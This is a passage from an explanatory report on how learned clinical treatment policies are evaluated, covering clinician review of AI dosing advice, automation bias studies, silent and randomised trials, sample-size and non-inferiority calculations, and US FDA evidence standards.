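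All six policies with a mortality estimate appeared to outperform clinicians, but Luo and colleagues' experiments showed that even deliberately bad policies can easily appear to do so. The stated spread of ±0.48 percentage points around 1.38% reflects differences between five training runs, not uncertainty about patient outcomes.

The experiment gives better evidence that the guardian kept the policy close to clinical practice. With the guardian, 54.9% of recommended doses were close to the clinicians', compared with 0.004% for the same algorithm without it.

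## Clinician review, and what clinicians ask to see

When software only advises, a clinician can refuse a harmful dose that the software's built-in rules failed to block. Clinician review makes the policy safe only if the clinician can recognise a bad recommendation, has time to do so, is not swayed by it, and can act on any doubt. Experiments, mostly with simulated patients, suggest that clinicians often meet these conditions but not reliably.

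### The joint policy of clinician and system

Patients receive whatever the clinician gives after seeing the advice. The pattern of those choices is the *joint policy* of clinician and system. If s is the recorded state, x is what the clinician knows that the records lack, and π(s) is the recommendation, the joint policy is the probability

μ(a | s, x, π(s))

that the clinician gives treatment a. Its value can be higher or lower than the value of π, the policy that developers usually evaluate.

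Here is an invented example. Suppose 1,000 patients each need one treatment decision, and 200 of them would die under the clinicians' own choices. The software gives good advice for 900 patients, and following all of it would prevent 27 deaths. Its advice for the other 100 is bad, and following all of it would cause 20 deaths. If clinicians follow a share g of the good advice and a share b of the bad advice, spread evenly across patients, the expected number of deaths is

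200 − 27g + 20b.

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | – | – | 200 |
| Clinicians follow everything | 100% | 100% | 193 |
| Clinicians filter well | 71% | 17% | 184 |
| Clinicians filter badly | 30% | 50% | 202 |

The rates in the third row come from a simulation in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). At those rates, the clinicians and the software do better together than either would alone. In the last row, more patients die than with no software, even though the policy itself is better than the clinicians. Clinicians might filter advice this badly if the bad advice resembled their usual practice and the good advice looked strange.

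A valid guarantee that at most 195 patients would die under the policy does not cover the last row, and a proof that the software never recommends a toxic dose does not prevent a doctor from giving one. Developers can't estimate g and b from historical records, because the clinicians who treated those patients had no advice to follow.

Clinicians can also follow part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) retrained the AI Clinician on newer records and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians at one American hospital system. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged the fluids and vasopressors of four real patients, and saw no advice for the first. The researchers chose moments when the software's advice differed from the most common treatment in the records. Clinicians who saw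 the advice matched it on both fluids and vasopressors 42% of the time, compared with 33% for those who had not seen it.

Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the advice, three either accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two always followed at least part of it. The other twelve "negotiated", for example by giving the recommended fluids but postponing the vasopressor. Clinicians using the software departed from the senior doctors' majority choice in 36 decisions, and only six of those choices fully matched the recommendation. The sample is small, but it shows how a patient could receive a combination that neither the clinician nor the policy would have chosen alone. If a policy recommends less fluid together with more vasopressor, a doctor who cuts the fluid and delays the vasopressor may leave low blood pressure untreated.

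### Recognising bad advice

In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, 38 intensive-care physicians each reviewed six sepsis patients in a mock hospital room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. They prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses, saw a recommendation, and prescribed again. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each physician. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase vasopressors for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

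The researchers then asked whether the physicians would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% also includes cases where physicians asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have prevented the dose.

Real errors may be harder to catch than the unsafe doses in the study, which were extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the stopping rate. The 71% figure for good advice is probably also too high, since a physician may let a dose go ahead without being willing to prescribe it.

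Doctors also disagree about what a normal dose is. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the 19 physicians in the simulation who had usable eye-tracking data. Before they saw any advice, their fluid doses differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 ml an hour. A policy that improves on current practice must sometimes recommend unusual doses, and a doctor may not be able to tell whether an unusual dose is better or harmful.

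Doctors might learn from patients' results that the software is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 105 physicians, who decided whether to give an unproven drug to 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. AI labels shown to the physicians marked half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each patient's result immediately.

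The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, so the false label lowered the second group's expected recovery rate by 17 percentage points. The physicians also rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50. In a second experiment with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was 0.

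The participants were recruited online and reported their own profession. They knew nothing about the disease or the patients apart from the labels and results, so relying on the labels at first was reasonable. But they got much clearer feedback than doctors treating sepsis, who may not learn a patient's 90-day outcome.

### Time to review

The physicians in the simulation worked without time pressure, and those in the eye-tracking analysis took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. A system that makes a recommendation for each patient every four hours would produce 120 a day in a unit with 20 patients. Reviewing them all at that pace would take almost 11 hours, so physicians would probably look closely at only some of them.

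Time pressure may increase reliance on software, but it is unclear by how much. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study in computational pathology, describes conflicting results and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes some evidence that effort matters. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested, and they were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort. A hospital could create the same problem by letting doctors accept a dose with one click but requiring a written reason to refuse it.

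Software can also prompt doctors to take more time. The trial *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* randomly assigned 92 physicians to answer questions about managing patients with or without the language model. *Better Together*, the hospital's account of the trial (Mitchell, 2025), reports that physicians with the model performed better and spent more time on each case. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking longer.

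### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers can measure it by counting how often clinicians abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. This requires a known right answer, which sepsis dosing usually lacks, so many sepsis experiments measure only how much the advice changes the dose clinicians choose.

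Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for 16 patients each on a computer. For each patient, the doctor saw no advice, other doctors' prescriptions, a dose suggested by an AI, or the AI's dose with an explanation of which measurements had influenced it most. The table shows how much each kind of information changed the doses, in either direction, compared with no advice.

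| Information shown | Change in fluid (ml/hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms/kg/minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Only the changes with AI advice were statistically significant. Adding an explanation made little difference, and neither a doctor's experience nor their attitude to AI much affected how closely they followed the advice.

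A doctor can also refuse a dose and still move towards it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as

(final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose).

Suppose a doctor first chooses a vasopressor dose of 0.2, sees a recommendation of 0.8, and settles on 0.35. The influence is 0.25, because the doctor moved a quarter of the way toward the recommendation. The doctor has rejected the recommendation but increased the dose by 75%. In the simulation, influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, even though physicians stopped the unsafe doses far more often.

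Experiments on diagnosis can show harm more directly because the right answer is known. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They could consult ChatGPT's advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). No group worked without AI, so this gap includes both the benefit of correct advice and the harm from wrong advice.

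*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a larger effect in a study by Dratsch and colleagues. In that study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. A reliable clinical system would build trust in the same way, leaving its users less prepared for its rare errors.

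*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* paired good and deliberately poor antidepressant recommendations with different explanations. According to Nagendran and colleagues, the explanations did not protect clinicians from the poor advice.

Automation bias may be weaker in real work than in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported it and four that did not. The four had all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine had used online workers with little reason to check the advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference, even in treatment plans, between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment and the notes of those who did not.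 This makes widespread copying unlikely, but it doesn't show how the physicians would have responded to a dangerous recommendation.

Clinicians can also trust software too little. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes *algorithm aversion*, in which people lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans. In the invented example, clinicians who followed 10% of the good advice and none of the bad would prevent about three deaths out of a possible 27.

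### Acting on a doubt

Doubt protects a patient only if it leads the clinician to do something useful. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, physicians wanted a senior or second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice and in 57% after seeing an unsafe recommendation. Junior physicians asked for one more often than senior physicians (70% versus 28%). Festor and colleagues therefore suggest that juniors may need access to senior advice when they use some of these tools.

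Colleagues can also talk a physician out of a correct decision. In one unsafe case per physician, the "nurse" made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to allowing it. That is too few to estimate how often this would happen in a hospital.

Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 eye fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. But they did not look significantly more at the explanations, the chart or the monitor, so they apparently judged the dose mostly on what they already knew. Nagendran and colleagues caution that the eye-tracking sample was too small to rule out a difference in attention to the explanations.

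### What clinicians can add

Clinician review is most valuable when the clinician knows something that isn't in the records. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, 11 of the 24 participants said they would want to examine the patient before deciding. They mentioned ultrasound and the leg raise, in which a clinician lifts the patient's legs to see whether the extra blood returning to the heart improves circulation. One said these tests would settle a disagreement with the software about how much fluid to give. Others wanted to see how ill the patient looked.

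Observations like these cause hidden confounding in the records, but a doctor reviewing the software's advice can use them. Suppose fluid would help half the patients in one recorded state and harm the other half. The policy has to recommend the same thing for all of them, so it will be right for half. A doctor with a bedside test that is 90% accurate could choose correctly for 90% of them. The joint policy can therefore be better than any policy learned from the records alone.

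The experiments mostly exclude this advantage. Sivaraman and colleagues gave participants only recorded data and a brief case description, and the physicians in the simulation examined a mannequin. Both studies may therefore underestimate how well clinicians can correct bad advice.

Clinicians can also compensate for a policy's coarse design. Some participants would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours and preferred to check its effect after one or two hours. Another participant objected to a recommendation of 75 ml of fluid over four hours, saying, "I've never ordered such a small dose of fluids."

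### The evidence clinicians ask for

Clinicians value explanations, but their approval is a poor measure of safety. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with a chart of the most influential measurements, and they reported a greater boost to their confidence. However, they were no more likely to agree with the advice. In the eye-tracking study, physicians' ratings of the explanations did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations.

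The chart also explained only why the software had assigned the patient to a particular state, and gave no reason to believe that the recommended dose was best for that state. Explanations can still help developers find faults, as when Gross found that a sepsis policy relied mainly on the previous fluid dose. They also matter to American regulators, who consider whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

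Eight participants expected the software to follow sepsis guidelines, which put fluids before vasopressors. Checking a policy against the guidelines is a good way to find gross errors. It is a weaker test of benefit, because a policy that always followed the guidelines could not improve on them, and some evidence supports giving vasopressors earlier.

One participant suggested comparing the software with a doctor's own decisions and letting it run overnight if they agreed 95% of the time. In a unit that receives 120 recommendations a day, that would mean six daily disagreements. The agreement rate doesn't show whether any of those six doses are dangerous.

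Several clinicians said they would read about how developers built and tested a tool before using it. They would also consider the developers' reputation and the journal that published the results, which are only indirect signs of quality. Testing the software on the hospital's own records is more informative because it can reveal missing measurements, incorrect units or patients unlike those in the training data, though it does not remove hidden confounding.

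Showing clinicians how uncertain a recommendation is can help them decide which ones to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from a language model, which was wrong in three. One group was told how accurate the model usually was and saw a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating from three other language models beside each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Software can also withhold advice when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias but increased missed cases (false negatives).

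For a treatment policy, the display could show how many similar patients had received the recommended dose. A low number would mean that the advice had little support, but a high number could be falsely reassuring if the records were confounded. Sivaraman and colleagues tried a display that coloured each option by how often clinicians had chosen it. Some participants found it reassuring, while others worried that it would steer novices towards common mistakes.

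Clinicians also ask for trials. In the prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, 86 doctors rated the importance of randomised trials at 3.33 on a five-point scale, and that of observational evidence at 3.01. Some of the clinicians whom Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed wanted a randomised trial, but others suggested comparing the outcomes of patients whose doctors accepted the advice with those of patients whose doctors did not. That comparison could make useless advice look beneficial, because participants were more willing to accept unexpected recommendations for stable patients, who would probably have done better anyway.

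A randomised trial of the software avoids this problem and measures the joint policy directly. However, Sivaraman and colleagues point out that clinicians may not follow the advice until a trial has shown that it works, which a trial may not do unless they follow it.

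## Prospective studies

A prospective study tests a system on patients as they arrive, under a protocol that the researchers fix in advance. Designs range from the most cautious, in which nobody acts on the software's output, to the most informative, in which researchers randomly select the patients whose clinicians receive it.

### Silent trials

A *silent trial*, or shadow-mode study, runs the software on live data but hides the output from the staff treating the patients. Live data contain problems that researchers have often cleaned out of historical datasets, such as late laboratory results, missing readings and changed equipment. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its accuracy score is the probability that it ranks an infant with a blockage above one without. The score fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent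 trial, which is no better than guessing. The mix of ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had all shifted. After the team corrected for these changes, the score recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two independent sets of silent data.

A treatment policy has no comparable score, because patients in a silent trial receive the clinicians' doses and nobody learns what the policy's doses would have done. Researchers can still count how often the policy produces no recommendation, exceeds its dose limits, or is applied to a patient unlike any in its training records. Imperial College London's planned real-time test of the AI Clinician would answer questions of this kind. *AI as an intervention* suggests also measuring an early outcome linked to the one that matters. In sepsis, that might be blood pressure a few hours later, but it would still reflect the clinicians'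 doses.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that silent trials vary widely in terminology and reporting, and that no formal guidance exists. A claim that a system "passed" a silent trial therefore means little without a list of what the researchers checked.

### Early clinical evaluation

In an *early clinical evaluation*, a few clinicians see the policy's advice and use it to treat a small number of patients under close supervision. Researchers learn whether staff understand the advice, how often they reject it, and whether anything goes obviously wrong.

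DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for these studies. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups helped develop it, and it focuses on clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, has 17 items specific to artificial intelligence and 10 general ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes two guidelines for larger trials, SPIRIT-AI for the protocol and CONSORT-AI for the final report. All three cover what researchers should disclose, so a study of a dangerous system could still satisfy every item.

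In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues took an insulin policy through these early stages. They trained it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients, evaluated it by weighted importance sampling, and compared its doses with doctors' doses on past cases. Endocrinologists then reviewed its recommendations for 20 patients at the bedside. Finally, 16 patients received five days of treatment guided by the software, and their physicians adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average glucose fell from 200 mg/dL on the first day to 155 mg/dL on the last, and no patient had severe hypoglycemia.

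The study had no comparison group. The patients were admitted for poorly controlled glucose, and regular meals and daily dose changes would probably have lowered it under any competent care. None of the 16 patients had a severe low, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%.

### Randomising patients

Prospective data can be confounded in the same way as old records. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert, that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. But the response was not randomized, so patients whose alerts went unanswered may have been in busier units or had more confusing illnesses.

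In an *individually randomised trial*, chance decides whether each patient's clinicians receive the software's recommendations. The two groups are therefore alike on average, even in characteristics the records omit, so hidden confounding cannot bias the comparison. Researchers don't need to estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment or model how patients respond. The result describes the joint policy of clinician and software, not the software alone.

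Staff and patients usually know who has the software, so the groups can still differ in the rest of their care. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) compared the iLet pump with standard care. The trial also gave the pump group, but not the comparison group, a blood glucose meter, a ketone meter and instructions for dealing with a failed infusion set. The 219 people in the pump group made 64 unscheduled visits, while the 107 in the comparison group made 12. Some of the pump's benefit may have come from this extra support.

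### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose mortality is 25% under current care and a policy would reduce it to 22%. The number of patients needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two mortality rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real effect of this size, at 80%. With these figures,

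n ≈ 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 3,130.

The two arms together need about 6,260 patients, and even then one such trial in five would miss the effect.

Halving the difference in mortality between arms roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. If clinicians followed only half the advice and the benefit halved too, mortality would fall from 25% to 23.5%, and each arm would need about 12,800 patients. A policy that mostly agrees with clinicians is also hard to test, because the expected difference is small. Lee and colleagues estimated that their diuretic policy would lower mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%, a difference that would take about 35,000 patients per arm to detect.

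Researchers could test that policy with far fewer patients by randomising them only when they reach one of the two states in which it departs from usual practice. In those states, estimated mortality was 3.8% under usual practice and 2.2% under the policy, so about 1,780 patients per arm would be enough. Roughly a third of hospital stays passed through those states, so researchers would need to screen about 11,000 admissions. The trial would have to be larger if the estimate from past records overstates the policy's benefit.

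### Randomising hospitals or single decisions

A doctor who has learned from the software's advice may begin to treat comparison patients in the same way, which would hide any benefit. A *cluster trial* reduces this problem by randomising whole wards or hospitals. But patients in one hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information than an unrelated patient would. The required number rises by a factor of

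1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between hospitals. With 200 patients per hospital and ρ at 0.01, the factor is about 3. The sepsis trial would then need about 9,400 patients, or 47 hospitals, in each arm.

In a *stepped-wedge trial*, every hospital starts with usual care and switches to the software at a randomly chosen date. This design suits a health service that intends to install the software everywhere but can't do so all at once. Patients treated with the software tend to enter the study later than the others, so a general improvement in care could look like a benefit of the software. Analysts have to estimate and adjust for that trend.

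A *micro-randomised trial* randomises every decision for every participant. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, an app that decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send each person a prompt about brushing their teeth. The chance of a prompt depended on the estimated probability that it would help at that moment. Every Sunday, the algorithm updated its estimates with data from all participants. The usable data covered about 10,000 randomised decisions for 72 people.

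This design works when the outcome follows soon after the decision and the effect fades quickly. Sepsis dosing meets neither condition, because the AI Clinician's only outcome is measured at 90 days and fluid given at one step still affects the patient at the next. Some practical faults appear only in live use. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that an engineering error in Oralytics spoiled the data of seven of the 79 participants, although the team had already run a pilot with 10 people.

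### Non-inferiority margins

Software that doses insulin as well as a specialist would be useful in a hospital without a specialist. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by more than a margin chosen beforehand. The new treatment passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the two lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a noninferiority trial in 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals. For five days, either a learned system recommended each patient's insulin doses, subject to a physician's approval, or senior endocrinologists chose them. Glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage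 points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). The lower limit of the interval was above the noninferiority margin of −6 points, so the system met the trial's criterion for being no worse than the endocrinologists.

A loss of six percentage points would mean almost an hour and a half less in range each day, which some patients might not accept. The interval excludes a loss of more than about 40 minutes. In the bionic pancreas trial, the margin for time below 54 mg/dL was one percentage point. The median at the start was 0.2%, so a sixfold increase could have met that margin. The upper limit on the increase was 0.04 points, well within the margin.

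Non-inferiority is easier to show when people ignore the new treatment, because both groups then receive much the same care. This was not a problem in the trial by Ying and colleagues, which compared software with endocrinologists, because physicians adopted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations.

### Surrogate outcomes

Time in range is a *surrogate outcome*, a measurement that stands in for something that matters more to patients, such as avoiding blindness or death. Surrogates allow smaller trials because every patient contributes a measurement, whereas only some die. Ying and colleagues calculated that they needed 142 participants. A trial with the same power would need about 29,400 patients in each arm to show that a policy raised a 25% mortality rate by no more than one percentage point. Surrogates also respond within days, while the complications of diabetes take years to develop.

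A treatment can improve a surrogate outcome and still harm the patient. In the NICE-SUGAR trial, published in 2009, tight control of blood sugar in intensive care lowered glucose as intended, but more patients died than under conventional control. A sepsis trial that measured only blood pressure would run the same risk. Komorowski and colleagues avoided it when training the AI Clinician by rewarding the policy for patient survival.

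### Stopping a trial early

An independent safety board usually examines the results during a trial so that it can stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. Each look adds a chance of a false alarm, and five equally spaced looks at the usual 5% threshold raise the overall chance to about 14%.

The O'Brien–Fleming rule avoids this by requiring very strong evidence at first. With five looks at the sepsis trial, the first would come after about 630 patients in each arm, and mortality would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to stop the trial. At the last look, a difference of 2.2 points would be enough, compared with 2.1 in a trial with no early looks. Boards often accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. A trial that stops early for benefit also tends to overestimate the effect, because stopping is more likely when chance has made the treatment look better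 than it is.

### The trials so far

The next table distinguishes rules *learned* from data before the trial, *adaptive* rules that keep adjusting during use, and *engineered* rules that designers wrote. It includes REINFORCE, which tested text messages encouraging people with diabetes to take their medication (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024, *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*). It also includes a Control-IQ+ pump software trial that *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* calls the largest to date in type 2 diabetes.

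*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the neural-net artificial pancreas. The number of participants comes from Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*. The trial was a *crossover trial*, in which each participant uses both treatments in random order. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months.

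| System | Type of rule | Design | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin advice (Wang and colleagues) | Learned, by reinforcement learning | Single group | 16 | Average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL |
| Insulin advice (Ying and colleagues) | Learned | Individually randomised | 149 | Non-inferior to senior endocrinologists |
| Neural-net artificial pancreas | Learned, by copying an engineered controller | Crossover | 15 | Time in range 86.1%, against 87.3% for the original |
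| REINFORCE messages | Adaptive, by reinforcement learning | Individually randomised | 60 | Adherence 13.6 points higher (1.7 to 27.1) |
| Oralytics prompts | Adaptive, by reinforcement learning | Micro-randomised | 79 | Controlled trial planned to follow in 2025 |
| Bionic pancreas | Adaptive, adjusting to each user | Individually randomised | 326 | HbA1c 0.5 points lower (0.3 to 0.6) |
| Control-IQ+ in type 2 diabetes | Engineered | Individually randomised | 319 | HbA1c 0.6 points lower (0.4 to 0.8) |

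The two largest trials tested closed-loop devices whose designers built in knowledge of how insulin works. Their success is only weak evidence that a policy learned from hospital records would work, because such a policy may reflect confounding in those records. The only randomised evidence in the table for a policy of that kind is the five-day trial by Ying and colleagues, who describe their system as machine learning but not as reinforcement learning.

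The neural-net artificial pancreas avoids confounding because its network learned from about 4.5 million simulated days of an existing controller's decisions. Given the same inputs, the network's and controller's doses differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin an hour. The efficiency gain in the title of the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) appears to be in computing. The network took 1.4 milliseconds to calculate a dose, compared with 8.3 for the controller, and glucose control was about the same. The trial was too small to establish non-inferiority, and each session took place in a hotel and lasted less than a day.

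A learned model can also be one part of an engineered system. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) added a neural network that detects meals so that users need not announce them. In a randomised crossover trial, the network detected 83.3% of meals, with an average delay of 26 minutes. One detection in six was false, which matters because the system gives insulin when it detects a meal.

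REINFORCE doesn't show whether the learning itself helped, because the comparison group received no messages. Its estimate is also fragile, since the 6.6-point difference in average adherence (74.3% with messages and 67.7% without) doubled after adjustment for patients' characteristics. DIAMANTE, a trial of messages encouraging physical activity, was better designed to test whether the learning helped. According to *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, one group received messages chosen by the algorithm, another received messages chosen at random, and a third received only a weekly question about mood.

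Rodrigues and colleagues searched for randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin systems up to July 2026 and included seven, none published after 2025. In a trial of ABC4D, a dose calculator that adapts to its user, participants accepted 78.7% of its suggested mealtime doses, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary calculator, and their time in range did not improve. A trial of PEPPER, a similar calculator with added safety features, also found no significant improvement, but it ended early because a device it relied on was discontinued.

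The clearest benefit in the review came from a voice assistant that applied fixed, clinician-approved dosing rules. Over eight weeks, it changed each patient's dose an average of 7.3 times, and 81.3% of its users reached their glucose target, compared with 1.6 changes and 25% under standard care. Frequent adjustment probably explains more of this result than any learning does.

No randomised trial of a learned sepsis policy on patients appears to have been published by October 2026. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review from June 2026, still lists prospective evaluation as a step that policies like the AI Clinician need before deployment. The closest recent study randomised doctors instead of patients. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 228 American critical care physicians each made six difficult treatment decisions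 with one of three kinds of advice. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had followed every recommendation. The physicians corrected much of the bad advice, but the experiment can't show whether patients would have lived longer.

### What a successful trial leaves open

A trial's result may not hold in other hospitals. Ying and colleagues studied patients on specialist diabetes wards in one city and excluded people with severe infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease. The comparison also depended on the skill of three senior endocrinologists, all co-authors of the paper. In a hospital where junior doctors set the doses, the system might do better by comparison, or the staff might be less able to spot its mistakes.

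The second gap is *rare harms*. In the bionic pancreas trial, there were 17.7 events of severe low blood sugar per 100 person-years with the pump (about ten events) and 10.8 with standard care (about three events; p = 0.39). A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from just under a half to about six, so the pump could have halved the risk or multiplied it several times. Detecting a true difference as large as the observed one with 80% power would take nearly 1,900 people in each group, followed for the same 13 weeks.

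The results of even a large trial at many hospitals may not hold later. Doctors may check the policy's advice less carefully once they trust it, new drugs may change what counts as good treatment, and the developer may update the software.

### Entry to a trial or entry to practice

*AI as an intervention* treats off-policy evaluation and silent trials as ways to select a system before running an expensive randomised trial. On this view, a lower limit on a policy's performance, computed from past records, should be used to decide whether to test the policy in a trial, not whether to adopt it in practice.

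If the limit is wrong, a trial's comparison group reveals the harm and the safety board can stop the study. In ordinary practice, clinicians could easily attribute a rise in mortality from 25% to 28% to a bad winter. Suppose 100 policies pass the test on past records, but only 20 of them reduce mortality and the other 80 make no difference. Without trials, all 100 could enter practice. If each first goes through a trial with 80% power, about 16 of the useful policies will show a benefit, along with about two of the useless ones. These proportions are invented, but drugs also often fail their final trials.

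Trials may be too slow for software that changes. Ying and colleagues screened their first patient in October 2021 and published in May 2025, although each patient took part for only five days. A developer might have replaced the system several times by then. However, screening took only 11 of those 43 months, and faster analysis and publication could have saved much of the other 32. The sepsis trial could recruit its 6,260 patients in 15 months, rather than decades, if a hospital network treated 10,000 eligible patients a year and half of them joined. Half of those recruited would receive the software's advice during the trial.

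Developers can also keep the system fixed during a trial. Trella and colleagues point out that changing an algorithm mid-trial makes it hard for others to know what the participants received or to repeat the study. Oralytics updated itself weekly, but by a procedure that the team had registered beforehand, with automatic fallbacks for technical failures. Such a trial tests the whole learning procedure, which could produce a different policy if another hospital ran it on its own patients.

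The objection is strongest for systems built on language models, which suppliers replace often. Testing each version only against the one before is risky, because five updates that each raise mortality by one percentage point could all pass a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin. Together they would raise it by five points. Hospitals could instead keep randomising some patients to an earlier version that has already done well in a trial.

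The chance of detecting harm from an update depends on how many patients stay on the earlier version. Suppose an update raises mortality from 22% to 25% in a network that treats 10,000 patients a year. The network has a 58% chance of detecting the harm within a year if 1,000 of them stay on the earlier version, and a 94% chance if 5,000 do.

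## What regulators require

American law exempts some advisory software from review. For all other treatment policies, the developer must provide "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which does not always require a randomised trial. Experts judge how much evidence is enough, and the standard sets no confidence level or maximum rate of harm.

### Reasonable assurance

Section 860.7 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines when a device is reasonably safe and effective, and eCFR's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* still lists the section as current. A device is reasonably *safe* if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as directed, and if the evidence shows that it carries no unreasonable risk of illness or injury. It is reasonably *effective* if it will produce clinically significant results in "a significant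 portion of the target population".

The FDA may rely only on *valid scientific evidence*. This includes well-controlled investigations, studies without matched controls, well-documented case histories and substantial experience with a marketed device. It excludes isolated case reports, unsubstantiated opinions and reports with too little detail to evaluate. Evidence of effectiveness must come mainly from well-controlled investigations unless the FDA accepts other evidence.

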